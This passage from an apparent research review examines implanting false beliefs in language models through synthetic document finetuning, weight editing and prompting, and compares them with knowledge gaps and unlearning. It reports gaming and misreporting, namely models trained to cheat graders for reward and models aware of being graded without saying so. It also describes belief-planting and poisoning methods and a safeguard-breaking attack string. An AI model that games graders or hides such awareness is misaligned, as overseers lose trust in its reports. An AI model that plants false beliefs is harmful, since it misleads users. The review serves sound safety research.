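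**The model connects the claim with its consequences.** This is the weakest premise. Hase and colleagues tested it in a small artificial world. They took people and organisations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added statistical links between their properties. For instance, where a person studied made some occupations more likely than others. They trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on sentences about this world, until it had memorised more than 90 per cent of 100,000 facts.

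For comparison, they calculated what an ideal reasoner would believe after reading the same sentences. Its probability that a person has a given occupation is

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

where the sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. If the reasoner becomes nearly certain of a new school, one term dominates the sum, and the person's likeliest occupation becomes whatever is typical of people who studied there. One edit moved the education of a woman named Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. The ideal reasoner changed her likeliest occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new university but did not make the change.

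Across all edits that should have changed a second fact in this way, the model completed the edited sentence correctly essentially every time but gave the right answer about the second fact only 1 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on other people hardly changed. In the Coates example, the edit did not carry over even to the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

Hase and colleagues suggest this may be because models learn from a fixed collection of text, and that training doesn't reward them for revising old beliefs when new information arrives. A few more steps of next-token prediction are therefore unlikely to make a model revise its beliefs, since it never had to learn how. They also mention some contrary evidence from work in which models relied more on training data that had proved informative.

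The experiment is a harsh test because the model was tiny, broke basic rules of probability before any editing, and received each new fact as a bare sentence. A larger model might do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. But the failure resembles that of the models that learned that a robin is a bird without inferring that it can fly. Contradictory claims can apparently coexist in the same weights without affecting each other until a prompt or a chain of reasoning involves both.

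### What "Believe It or Not" tested

In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They implanted 24 claims in it, one at a time, and sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible each should be to the model.

| Class | Claims | Example | Related knowledge in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | New Zealand has a third main island | Basic facts that contradict the claim |
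| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | Knowledge that contradicts the claim on closer inspection |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports that contradict the claim |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing that contradicts the claim |

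The classes do not line up neatly with the three relations. The golf claim and the New Zealand claim both contradict something the model has read, but far more depends on the map of New Zealand than on one golfer's contract. The classes therefore measure roughly how much other knowledge a claim disturbs. (The published list has at least one apparent slip: its entry on the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025 describes what really happened.)

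Slocum and colleagues measured each claim's plausibility by giving the model two-option questions before SDF and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well SDF worked across the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well.

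They compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The other two were the weight-editing method AlphaEdit and SDF. They then gave the models three kinds of test in which the claim was relevant but was not the question:

- Downstream tasks asked for a piece of work, such as a program or a web page, in which the claim should make a difference.
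- Questions about causal implications asked about something the claim would affect, without stating the claim.
- Fermi estimates asked for a rough calculation of a quantity that would be different if the claim were true.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false version of the world better than the true one, and the researchers left out responses that were too ambiguous to judge.

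### How far the claims spread

Prompting and SDF both made the model use the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, whereas weight editing mostly failed. The main exception for prompting and SDF was that models used claims in the egregious class less reliably in downstream tasks. Some claims also affected the models' answers on distantly related topics. For example, models trained on a false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

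The success of prompting is a reason for caution. A prompt leaves the weights as they were, so a model can apply a claim widely while everything it learned earlier is still intact. Wide use shows that the model can connect the claim with other topics, but it does not show that the old knowledge has given way. (Prompted claims also collapsed much more easily than SDF claims when someone challenged them.)

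For claims about events after the training cutoff, SDF was filling a knowledge gap more than overriding a fact. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and often implanted a version in which the surprise never happened. The original model already found these less surprising versions likely, so it scored high without any training on them. When asked open-ended questions about such events, it declined to answer half the time because they came after its training data. After SDF, it declined 20 per cent of the time.

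The published transcripts also show that a response can mention a claim without clearly relying on it. One of the subtle falsehoods is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, a set of proportions linked to the golden ratio. When asked to estimate the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States, the SDF model cited the false research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the claim, but its estimate of $23 million was almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which did not mention it.

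Most of the SDF model's higher figure came from assuming 68 students per programme, where the other two assumed 20 and 25, and from adding $12.7 million of research income. The Fibonacci claim doesn't determine either number. This is only one set of transcripts, but it suggests that a judge could count an answer as consistent with the claim because it mentions the claim, even if the claim barely affects the result. The length of a year on Mars would make a stricter test, since the implanted law gives a different number from the familiar fact.

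### Why a background story helps

An implanted falsehood could be true in many possible worlds, so the researcher chooses one before training begins and describes it in the universe context, the background story from which synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts. For example, if the falsehood is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the researcher has to decide whether the Earth's year changes length or something keeps it the same.

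These stories can also explain away evidence against the claim. One of the egregious falsehoods is that Western intelligence services made up the Berlin Wall. Hundreds of photographs and pieces of concrete seem to refute this, so the story adds that builders put up a real wall in late 1989, after staged celebrations, to support the lie. Other stories add supporting detail. The one about a third island of New Zealand gives the island's area, its population (650,000) and its capital (Meridian). The false claim that Antarctica's bedrock would rise by 15 metres a year if the ice sheet collapsed comes with a cause (an unusually hot mantle) and the effect on sea level.

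Slocum and colleagues varied the documents and found that they produced much stronger belief when they were consistent with the background story and stated its content clearly. Realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed their claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody, so Llama apparently made little use of the sources it was given. This is a little surprising, because Hase and colleagues criticise ordinary edits for giving the model no source for judging a claim.

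The background story also makes the results on spread harder to interpret, because the model can repeat a consequence stated in the training documents without inferring anything. In the Fibonacci transcripts, the SDF model supports its advice with a study of 14 million trades, brain scans at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23 per cent, all of which come straight from the story. The model itself applied these details to a question about university courses. That is a form of generalisation, but it is easier than working out a new consequence and setting aside a familiar fact that contradicts it.

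Weight editing changes the object that a model retrieves for a subject. This suits single facts such as "The capital of France is Paris", but the method has no good way to implant a false story made of many connected claims. Slocum and colleagues tried to give it a fair chance by splitting each story into single sentences and editing in all of them.

A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect it with the other sentences. A longer sentence adds the missing context, but that context also gets into the representation that AlphaEdit uses as the subject, so the edit attaches to the whole phrase. Using more rewordings of each sentence gave no consistent improvement. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a claim without forming a coherent picture of the rest.

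The main difference between the two approaches may be the training text, although their models were also very different in size. The size of the change to the weights probably doesn't separate them. Hase and colleagues edited their small model with rank-1 LoRA, about the smallest adjustment that LoRA allows, and Slocum and colleagues found that an adapter of the same rank could implant strong beliefs in Llama if they trained it on the synthetic documents for ten passes instead of one.

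### Beliefs that stop at direct questions

In other work, implanted information spread much less. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training shifted the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in downstream tasks.

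The same study also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The shift in views weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected results on a downstream test of gender bias. The study concludes that training on stated preferences carries over into actions more readily than training on documents that present information as fact.

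This result conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' less than it appears to, because the two experiments tested different things. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F needs that number to program an oven, but a model that has read about conditions on factory farms can write a chicken recipe without using the information, and nothing in the information requires it to refuse. For facts about farming to change its behaviour, the model also needs some view about what matters, which the documents may not have taught. The political conversations presumably taught such views directly.

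Even so, the finding weakens any general claim that SDF changes what models do. It matches Apollo Research's experience that a model could recite an implanted claim and then ignore it in a task. The strong results in "Believe It or Not" come from tasks designed to make the claim relevant, some of which included a large hint. In the Fibonacci example, the programming task mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. A safer reading is that models use facts implanted by SDF when a task calls for them, but do so much less reliably when they must first decide that the fact should influence their choice.

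### Does conflict make a claim fade?

In an older experiment, memorised false text persisted as training continued, even though it contradicted the model's other knowledge. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five absurd paragraphs and mixed them into the fine-tuning of PaLM-8B, a Google model with eight billion weights. One paragraph claimed that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. Each paragraph had about 200 rewordings that kept the same few unusual keywords.

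Sun and colleagues then stopped showing the model the paragraphs, continued training it on ordinary instructions, and checked whether it could still predict the keywords. It remembered many of them for 10,000 steps or more, and ten presentations were enough to leave a lasting trace. The model remembered keywords from the absurd paragraphs, which were grammatical but contradicted common knowledge, longer than those from sensible paragraphs built from the same keywords or from scrambled versions of the absurd ones.

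This result need not contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding that egregious claims are the hardest to implant. Sun and colleagues measured whether a model could finish a strange sentence, and a model can learn to complete a sentence with "toilet" without treating the sentence as true. The later instruction training also contained nothing aimed at correcting the absurd claims. Its weight changes were almost unrelated to those that stored a claim (a cosine similarity of 0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction), so little in that training would have weakened the memorized claims. Continuing training on text about the true facts would better test whether conflict weakens a belief.

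The absurd claims also affected the model's answers to other questions. After learning the paragraph about mammals, the model used the number 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travel. The claim spread to these answers because they shared its subject and called for a number, whereas the argument that every falsehood must conflict with related knowledge depends on the model following a claim's logical consequences.

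### One model, two laws of gravity

The model trained on the inverse cube law is the clearest example of how a contradiction can persist. Slocum and colleagues report that it used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when they showed it a text making the same claim and asked what was wrong with the text.

One explanation is that the two requests lead the model to draw on different knowledge. A physics problem resembles the situations in the synthetic documents, where the inverse cube law is the formula to use. A request to find an error makes the model compare the text with what else it has read about gravity, including the inverse square law, one of the most familiar formulas in physics. Hase and colleagues discuss another possibility, that a language model is more like a simulator of many authors than a single agent. Training may then have changed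 what the model predicts one kind of author would write, but not what it predicts for others. The model's answers are consistent with both explanations.

Either way, the model retained the true law after training. It does not fully believe either law by Wang and colleagues' standard of consistent behaviour. When Slocum and colleagues confronted SDF models with facts that contradicted their implanted claims, the models usually kept the claims, often by replying that the question called for "a nuanced understanding".

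## Studies that compare a gap with a falsehood

Few experiments create a knowledge gap in one model, implant a falsehood about the same subject in another, and test both in the same way. The closest match compares only how many questions the models answer correctly, so it doesn't show whether either would admit ignorance. Two looser comparisons recorded refusals, and in both, models declined to answer less often when they had false information than when they had none. This doesn't show that the falsehood was the cause, since true information would probably have had the same effect.

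### Filtering with and without false documents

The closest match is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and kept documents about weapons-related biology out of the training data for some. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion contained a larger share of scientific papers and instruction-following examples.

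The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms. Its strong version dropped every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase and 9.4 per cent in the last one. A weaker version passed the documents flagged in the last phase to a small classifier, which restored some of them. In a check on labelled documents, the word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but at best 58 per cent of what it flagged was relevant, so the gap also covers some harmless biology.

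O'Brien and colleagues measured the gap with WMDP-Bio, the benchmark that Gu and colleagues used for unlearning. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on its multiple-choice questions, so O'Brien's team removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered models 34 to 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the team scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options, the filtered models fell to roughly chance. The unfiltered model scored only 36 per cent in this format, so it did not know much of the material either.

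The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the removed topic. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on the topic, much as RMU does. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. However, 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, so a larger collection might fill the gap.

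Despite the gap, the filtered models could use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this unless the researchers also trained the models further on the topic.

O'Brien and colleagues expected false information to protect better than missing information. To test this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite about 24,000 documents on the removed topic in two ways. The subtle version swapped technical terms, names and numbers for wrong ones that a non-expert would not notice. The gross version included so much school-level cell biology that the text became partly nonsense. They mixed these documents into the last phase of training and compared the results with filtering alone.

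The false documents did not clearly help. They slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests they raised scores on the removed topic more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the false text may have made the models better at picking up hints in the questions, because it still sounded like biology. They also suggest that the documents together probably did not convey any coherent false belief, because Claude rewrote each one separately.

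The second reason seems especially important. If each document replaces a correct term with a different invention, no single wrong answer becomes much more likely relative to the right one. The rewriting instructions also did not target the test's wrong options, so even a coherent falsehood might not have lowered the scores. The instructions for the subtle version told Claude to leave anything below college level unchanged, so a model may have learned some true background biology from those documents, which would help it rule out bad options.

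The comparison is well matched in most respects, since the models shared an architecture, a filter and a set of tests. But the models given the falsehood already lacked most of the relevant knowledge, so it had little to contradict. If they formed no coherent belief from it, the experiment compares models that have a gap with models that have a gap and have also seen misleading text. The models had no formal chat training, so the study did not measure their willingness to say "I don't know".

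### When the false version took hold

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by their result because Wang and colleagues had gotten Claude 3.5 Haiku to give false information about four dangerous topics four months earlier. Besides the prompt with 400 examples, Wang and colleagues tried an automated attack that searches for a string of text that breaks a model's safeguards. The attack worked on the retrained models, which then gave the false version every time, but it failed on the original Haiku.

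Several differences could explain why Wang and colleagues' attempt worked and O'Brien and colleagues' did not. Wang and colleagues built the documents for each claim from a single background story, so the documents broadly agreed with one another. This may have helped, since Slocum and colleagues found that consistent documents produce stronger belief. The tests also differed. Wang and colleagues checked whether the model's answer contained the specific false version it had been trained on, whereas O'Brien and colleagues checked whether correct answers became rarer across hundreds of questions. A model could easily pass the first check without changing much on the second.

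Wang and colleagues also did not show that a falsehood protects better than a gap. They did not test a version of Haiku with the four topics removed, and they did not try to train the truth back in, the test on which filtering did so well. They acknowledge that many unlearning methods leave the true information in the weights, and suggest further training as a stricter test of implanted falsehoods. They also leave open whether a model with search tools could still help someone with a dangerous topic. A falsehood might prevent this better than a gap, because the retrieved information would conflict with a wrong answer the model had already learned. It might also do no better, if the model simply relies on the text it is given.

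The implant slightly lowered the retrained models' score on a standard test of resistance to harmful requests, from 0.96 to 0.90. Their general abilities stayed about the same, and scores on college chemistry did not fall for the two topics that involved making chemicals.

### Events after the training cutoff

In a footnote, Slocum and colleagues give refusal rates that provide a natural comparison between a knowledge gap and an implanted falsehood. When asked open-ended questions about events after Llama 3.3 70B's cutoff, the original model declined to answer about 50 per cent of them, and the models with implanted falsehoods declined about 20 per cent.

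The pair shares a starting model and a set of questions, but the comparison needs one more control. A model trained on true documents about the same events might also decline less often, because it has something to report. This control would be practical, since Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents can teach a model about true events after its cutoff about as well as real documents do. Without it, the drop can be attributed to having information, but not specifically to that information being false.

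The 50 per cent figure probably also overstates how often models recognise their gaps, because a date in the question can show the model that an event is too recent, and chat models often mention their cutoff. Questions about facts removed by unlearning contain no such clue. After unlearning with RMU, for instance, Zephyr-7B refused only about 1 per cent of questions about hazardous biology.

When the original model did answer, it often guessed the implanted version, so it was impossible to tell from the answer alone which model had given it. But a model trained on the false story might add invented details from its training documents.

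The 20 per cent of refusals that remained after training are odd, because the models had trained on tens of thousands of documents about the event. Perhaps the habit of citing a knowledge cutoff is strong enough to hide an implanted falsehood, just as refusal training can hide a true fact. Slocum and colleagues exclude refusals when they calculate belief, so their scores for these events cover only the questions that the models answered.

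These figures are approximate. Wang and colleagues had already reported the same two round numbers for a group of models and for events before and after the cutoff.

### An empty memory and a false one

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much sharper contrast, but involves no training. Teams of six AI agents submit claims to a shared store of notes, and the study compares rules for deciding which claims to admit. Another copy of the model then answers a question using only the store. All the content is fictional, so the model can't fall back on what it learned in training.

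When the store contained no admitted claims, the model declined to answer in all 1,551 tests. When it contained one false claim and no true one, the model repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of 553 tests. Adding a true claim made a large difference, though how large varied between models.

| Model | Gave the false answer when the false claim stood alone (%) | Mentioned the false answer when a true claim stood beside it (%) |
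|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 16 |

The last column includes replies that gave both answers. Across the four models, only 15 per cent of the 160 replies in this condition gave the false answer alone. That share rose to 42 per cent when three or more false claims appeared alongside one true claim. All the cases with a competing true claim came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so the benefit of having a true claim present might be smaller without such confirmation.

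This tests memory supplied in the prompt rather than knowledge learned in training. An empty store is visible in the prompt, so a model allowed to use nothing else has an obvious reason to decline. Nothing in the prompt shows when a fact is missing from the weights, which may be why models with trained-in gaps so often make something up. The near-total acceptance of a lone false claim is also less alarming than it looks, because the claim was false only within a story that the model had no other way to check.

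The condition with a true competitor is somewhat like the case where an implanted falsehood exists alongside a surviving belief. But both claims in the store are always in view together, while contradictory claims in the weights are not always.

### Substitutes for forgotten facts

Some methods produce a state between a gap and a falsehood. In an early example, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make it hard for a model to write about Harry Potter by using plausible substitutes.

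The effect of such training should depend on whether the substitutes are consistent. If every training passage gives Harry's school the same new name, the training implants a falsehood, but if each passage uses a different name, the model is more likely to confabulate. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote their documents separately, which is closer to the second case.

The training text always supplies an answer where the missing fact would go, so it trains the model to fill the gap but not to acknowledge it. A developer who wants the model to say when it doesn't know would have to teach that separately.

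### Unlearning a planted falsehood

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) studied the two states in sequence in *RESTOR*. They planted false facts in a model and then used unlearning to remove them. The correct facts might return if the model had retained them; otherwise, removing the false ones should leave a gap.

The experiment used Llama 3 8B and 1,051 facts about 50 well-known people and other subjects, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, and each falsehood appeared 60 times. Passages made up only of falsehoods had little effect. Adding correct facts about unrelated subjects made the passages more effective at planting the falsehoods, perhaps because it made them longer and more varied. In one version with a large share of unrelated facts, the model's accuracy fell from 65 to 46 per cent.

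Rezaei and colleagues then tried gradient ascent, NPO and a method based on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The table covers questions that the original model had answered correctly but the model with planted falsehoods had answered wrongly.

| Unlearning method | The right answer returned (%) | A new wrong answer appeared (%) | The wrong answer stayed the same (%) |
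|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73 | 20 | 6 |
| KL divergence | 39 | 50 | 11 |
| Gradient ascent | 21 | 66 | 12 |

NPO restored most of the right answers even though none of the unlearning documents stated them, so the true facts must have survived the planting in some form. Gradient ascent usually replaced the planted answer with a different wrong one. It also raised the probability of other plausible answers, as we would expect from confabulation. Because NPO recovered so much from the same starting model, gradient ascent must have damaged or hidden knowledge the model still had. Gradient ascent also made the model lose 32 per cent of the correct answers that the planting had left alone, compared with 4 per cent for NPO.

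Whether unlearning a falsehood restores the truth depends heavily on the method and on how well the original model knew the fact. After NPO, the model usually recovered facts of a kind it had originally known well, such as citizenship, but mostly did not recover causes of death or awards. Gradient ascent did less harm when the forget set contained only the false statements, without the unrelated material around them.

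In a harsher test, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in passages based on Wikipedia articles with the names of five of the articles' subjects, so that everything written about some "John" was now about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on the five subjects fell from 67 to 31 per cent, and no method raised it above 33. A jumble of false associations may be harder to undo than specific false facts, or it may have done more damage to begin with.

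NPO succeeded here, but on a much easier task than in Gu and colleagues' experiment, where it wrecked Zephyr-7B. Rezaei and colleagues planted the falsehoods with a small LoRA adapter and applied unlearning through a similarly configured one, so NPO only had to reverse a recent, limited change. Falsehoods that a model learns in ordinary pretraining might be harder to remove cleanly. The test also gave the model five worked examples before each question, all of which contained an answer. That format encourages the model to answer rather than admit that it doesn't know, so these results can't show how often a model would admit ignorance after unlearning a falsehood.

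### What a matched experiment would need

A direct comparison would use facts that the original model knows reliably across many phrasings. Implanting a falsehood in a normal model both teaches it a wrong answer and creates a conflict with a right one. The comparison could separate these two effects by using four versions of the same model.

| Training data | No false documents | Consistent false documents added |
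|---|---|---|
| Includes the topic | Ordinary knowledge | Falsehood that contradicts existing knowledge |
| Topic filtered out | Knowledge gap | Falsehood with little to contradict it |

The versions without false documents should train on the same amount of neutral text, so that extra training alone cannot explain a difference. Another version should learn the true fact from synthetic documents after filtering. If it refuses as rarely as the version with the falsehood, then having an answer, true or false, reduces refusals. All versions need the same chat training, because researchers cannot learn much about when a model would say "I don't know" if it has never learned to say it.

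The tests should begin with open questions, then rephrase them and challenge any refusal. A multiple-choice test should include the true answer, the implanted answer and other wrong answers of similar plausibility, to show whether errors concentrate on the implanted one. An "I don't know" option needs the irrelevant-sentence control that Gu and colleagues used. Finally, the researcher could put the true fact in the prompt, and then train each model on it, to see whether the gap or the falsehood is easier to correct.

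Filtering makes this expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total, even though their models are small by current standards. But they have released the filtered and unfiltered models, so another team could add the same consistent falsehoods to both without repeating the pretraining. The main obstacle would be finding enough suitable facts, because even the unfiltered model has little knowledge of the topic that was filtered out. If the filtered model accepted the falsehoods more readily and defended them better, that would be good evidence that surviving knowledge hinders an implanted falsehood.

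## Whether reasoning exposes an implanted falsehood

Reasoning rarely exposes a falsehood implanted in a language model. In tests on open models, critical questions mainly exposed claims that contradict basic knowledge, and extra thinking time exposed almost nothing. A knowledge gap should be even harder to expose because it contradicts nothing, though this argument is stronger for some gaps than for others.

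### What counts as detection

Detection by reasoning means that a model concludes, from other things it knows, that a claim it holds is false. A model can also drop a claim for worse reasons, such as pressure from a user who keeps objecting or a hint in the prompt that one of its beliefs is false.

Controls can separate these cases. A model that yields to pressure would also give up a true belief if the user pushed as hard, and a model that follows hints would report an error in a text that has none. A model that has really detected a falsehood should identify the false claim and, ideally, give the true fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that checking an implanted belief takes much the same techniques as checking any other belief.

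Keeping a claim is also ambiguous, because a model may believe it or only be pretending to. Slocum and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by inventing situations where the false answer would cause real harm. An ordinary model told to pretend gave up many of the subtle claims and the claims about events before its cutoff, while the SDF models kept them much more often.

### Critiques and debates

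Slocum and colleagues challenged the SDF versions of Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- A system prompt told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The model read a text containing the implanted claim and had to say what was false in it.
- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

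The system prompt lowered belief only slightly. Claims in the three more plausible classes mostly survived the other two challenges as well. Egregious claims were more fragile, especially when the model had to critique a text. In that test, the model trained on the inverse cube law identified the law as false. Telling the model that a different model had written the text sometimes helped it find the error.

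The critique prompt includes the claim that the text contains something false, so a model that finds fault is partly just following the prompt. In one published transcript, a model did this without detecting the error. It wrongly believed that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. When asked what was wrong with a text that said so, it raised a muddled objection about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that identifies the inverse cube law as the error in a physics text has done more than follow the prompt, because it has picked the right target from many possible ones.

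The debates were probably a weaker test than they sound. In the published Kansas debate, Claude mainly argued that a result of 52 to 48 per cent was too narrow to change the law at once. Even if correct, that would not show that the amendment had failed. Claude never mentioned that 59 per cent of voters had rejected it, so the SDF model could defend its claim without confronting the real result. A model that held the same claim only because of its prompt eventually yielded to pressure, apologising and calling its own account "problematic", but it never said that the amendment had failed.

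The scoring also misses some changes in belief, because Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers here too. If a model gave evasive answers under questioning, those answers would be excluded instead of lowering the belief score.

Belief in the implanted claim fell much more when Slocum and colleagues made it appear that the SDF model had found a detailed, accurate account of the subject in a web search. However, an ordinary model given the false account in the same way moved towards the falsehood by a comparable amount for most types of claim. The SDF model was therefore mostly deferring to an authoritative source rather than identifying which account was right.

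In a fairer test, the model saw both accounts and had to reason about which was more likely to be true. SDF models did not strongly prefer the false account when the claim was egregious. For those claims, enough of the old knowledge survived to affect the comparison.

### Longer reasoning

If a model holds a false claim along with facts that refute it, more thinking should give it more chances to bring them together. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to reason before it answers. They implanted six claims, two from each class except events after the cutoff, and lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways:

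- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They asked for increasingly long and rigorous analysis.
- They told the model to think aloud for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens by cutting off long reasoning and blocking the token that would end short reasoning.

The model was also told to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other known facts. The extra reasoning had a negligible effect in all three classes, and little effect when the model had the true and false accounts side by side.

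In one example from Slocum and colleagues' summary of the work, Qwen generated nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning about the temperature for baking cakes. The reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but Qwen still gave the wrong answer, 450°F, so the error was not due to a failure to recall the competing fact.

Once Qwen's reasoning had favoured one answer, it rarely switched to the other, doing so in at most 10 per cent of traces for any claim. Even if every switch had been towards the truth, reasoning could have lowered the rate of false answers by only about ten percentage points. The switches were usually towards the truth for egregious claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

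One reason may be that a model generates each token from everything it has already written. If its reasoning begins with 450°F, later text is more likely to support 450°F, so 30 steps of reasoning are far from 30 independent checks. Another reason, Slocum and colleagues suggest, is that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to question firmly held beliefs. Such training mostly rewards solving the problem, and questioning a basic fact seldom helps with that.

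Slocum and colleagues stopped the test at about 1,200 tokens because Qwen began to repeat itself, so the result may not apply to models that can use much longer reasoning productively. The six claims also left out the inverse cube law, which a model could check by calculating the length of a year on Mars.

One of the six claims contains an arithmetic error, at least as the paper briefly describes it. According to the Antarctic claim, bedrock would rise by 15 metres a year and complete 85 per cent of a total rise of 500 to 550 metres within 25 years. At that rate, it would rise 375 metres in 25 years, which is at most 75 per cent of the total. A model could find this mismatch without knowing any geology, but only if it did the multiplication.

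### Telling models about the method

A model that knows about SDF might be more likely to suspect its own beliefs. To test this, Slocum and colleagues took the Anthropic post that first described SDF and removed references to the claims in their test. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before implanting a claim. For another set, they put the post in the system prompt after implanting the claim. Neither approach reduced the models' belief in the claim.

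Belief fell slightly when the prompt included a more pointed warning that training had taught the model something false and that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief. But even this warning doesn't identify the false belief, so the model would have to search through everything it knows to find it.

When Slocum and colleagues asked models to name a false claim they had recently learned, those trained without the document tag and ordinary web pages sometimes named the right subject. They named it about as often when asked for a true claim, because training had made the subject prominent.

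Adding the tag and web pages almost eliminated this ability. A four-turn conversation with a second model could still help identify the claim, even though the second model did not know what the claim was. Asking about "surprising" beliefs often worked too, probably because words for surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. These questions could help an investigator, but a model that calls a belief surprising has not concluded that it is false.

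Slocum and colleagues opened each synthetic document with a warning that someone had written it to make models believe something false. The warnings weakened belief only in the egregious claims. When asked directly, the model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy. It could evidently spot the falsehood, but either it did not use that ability during training or training changed its belief anyway.

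### A search for spoken suspicion

Challenging a model directly cannot show how often it becomes suspicious on its own. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest search for spontaneous doubt in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which tests whether models follow the wishes of users and developers or do whatever the automatic grader rewards during training. They used SDF to implant beliefs about conflicting preferences, for example that the grader favours double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership favours single ones, and then checked whose preference the model followed.

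A model that recognised these preferences as fictional might guess the purpose of the experiment and change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore checked about 80,000 samples, each a model's attempt at a task, for signs that the model thought someone had planted the information to test it. Small AI graders scored every sample for suspicion, and GPT-5.4 rechecked any that scored above zero. The researchers reviewed the samples GPT-5.4 flagged, reading some in full and only the relevant passages of others.

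| Models | Samples | Flagged by small graders | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Doubts found on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to please a chosen authority | about 33,000 | 1,188 | 40 | 0 |
| Versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training | about 21,000 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Trained to cheat for reward | about 26,000 | 241 | 19 | 1 |

In the one positive case, the model wrote that the information about grading might be "a red herring". Later in the same attempt, it wrote that its code used double quotation marks and that the grader should reward this. The doubt was brief and apparently did not change its belief.

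The graders produced many false alarms, and Højmark and colleagues did not investigate how many real doubts the graders missed. Even if the graders missed nine doubts out of ten, finding none among 21,000 samples from o3 would suggest that fewer than about 30 samples, or 0.15 per cent, contained one. This rough calculation treats the samples as independent, but it suggests that expressed doubt was rare unless the graders were very poor at finding it.

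A bigger problem is that models may doubt a claim without writing that they do, and the scan covered only what they wrote. Højmark and colleagues cite an example of written reasoning being incomplete. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat their result as some evidence against disbelief, but not enough to rule it out.

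The tasks also gave the models little reason to examine the claims. Most of the implanted preferences concerned coding style and contradicted little else the models had learned, and the o3 models almost never mentioned the preferences of anyone except the grader. In one sample, o3's reasoning raised the suspicion that the task was testing its priorities, but it still cited as fact a 96 per cent pass rate for the grader's preferred style, a figure from the synthetic documents.

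When Højmark and colleagues stated similar preferences in the prompt, models occasionally recognised the conflict as a test, and GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that it was a "trap". A model can notice and comment on an explicit conflict in the prompt, but a belief learned through SDF comes with no such cue.

### Do larger models notice more?

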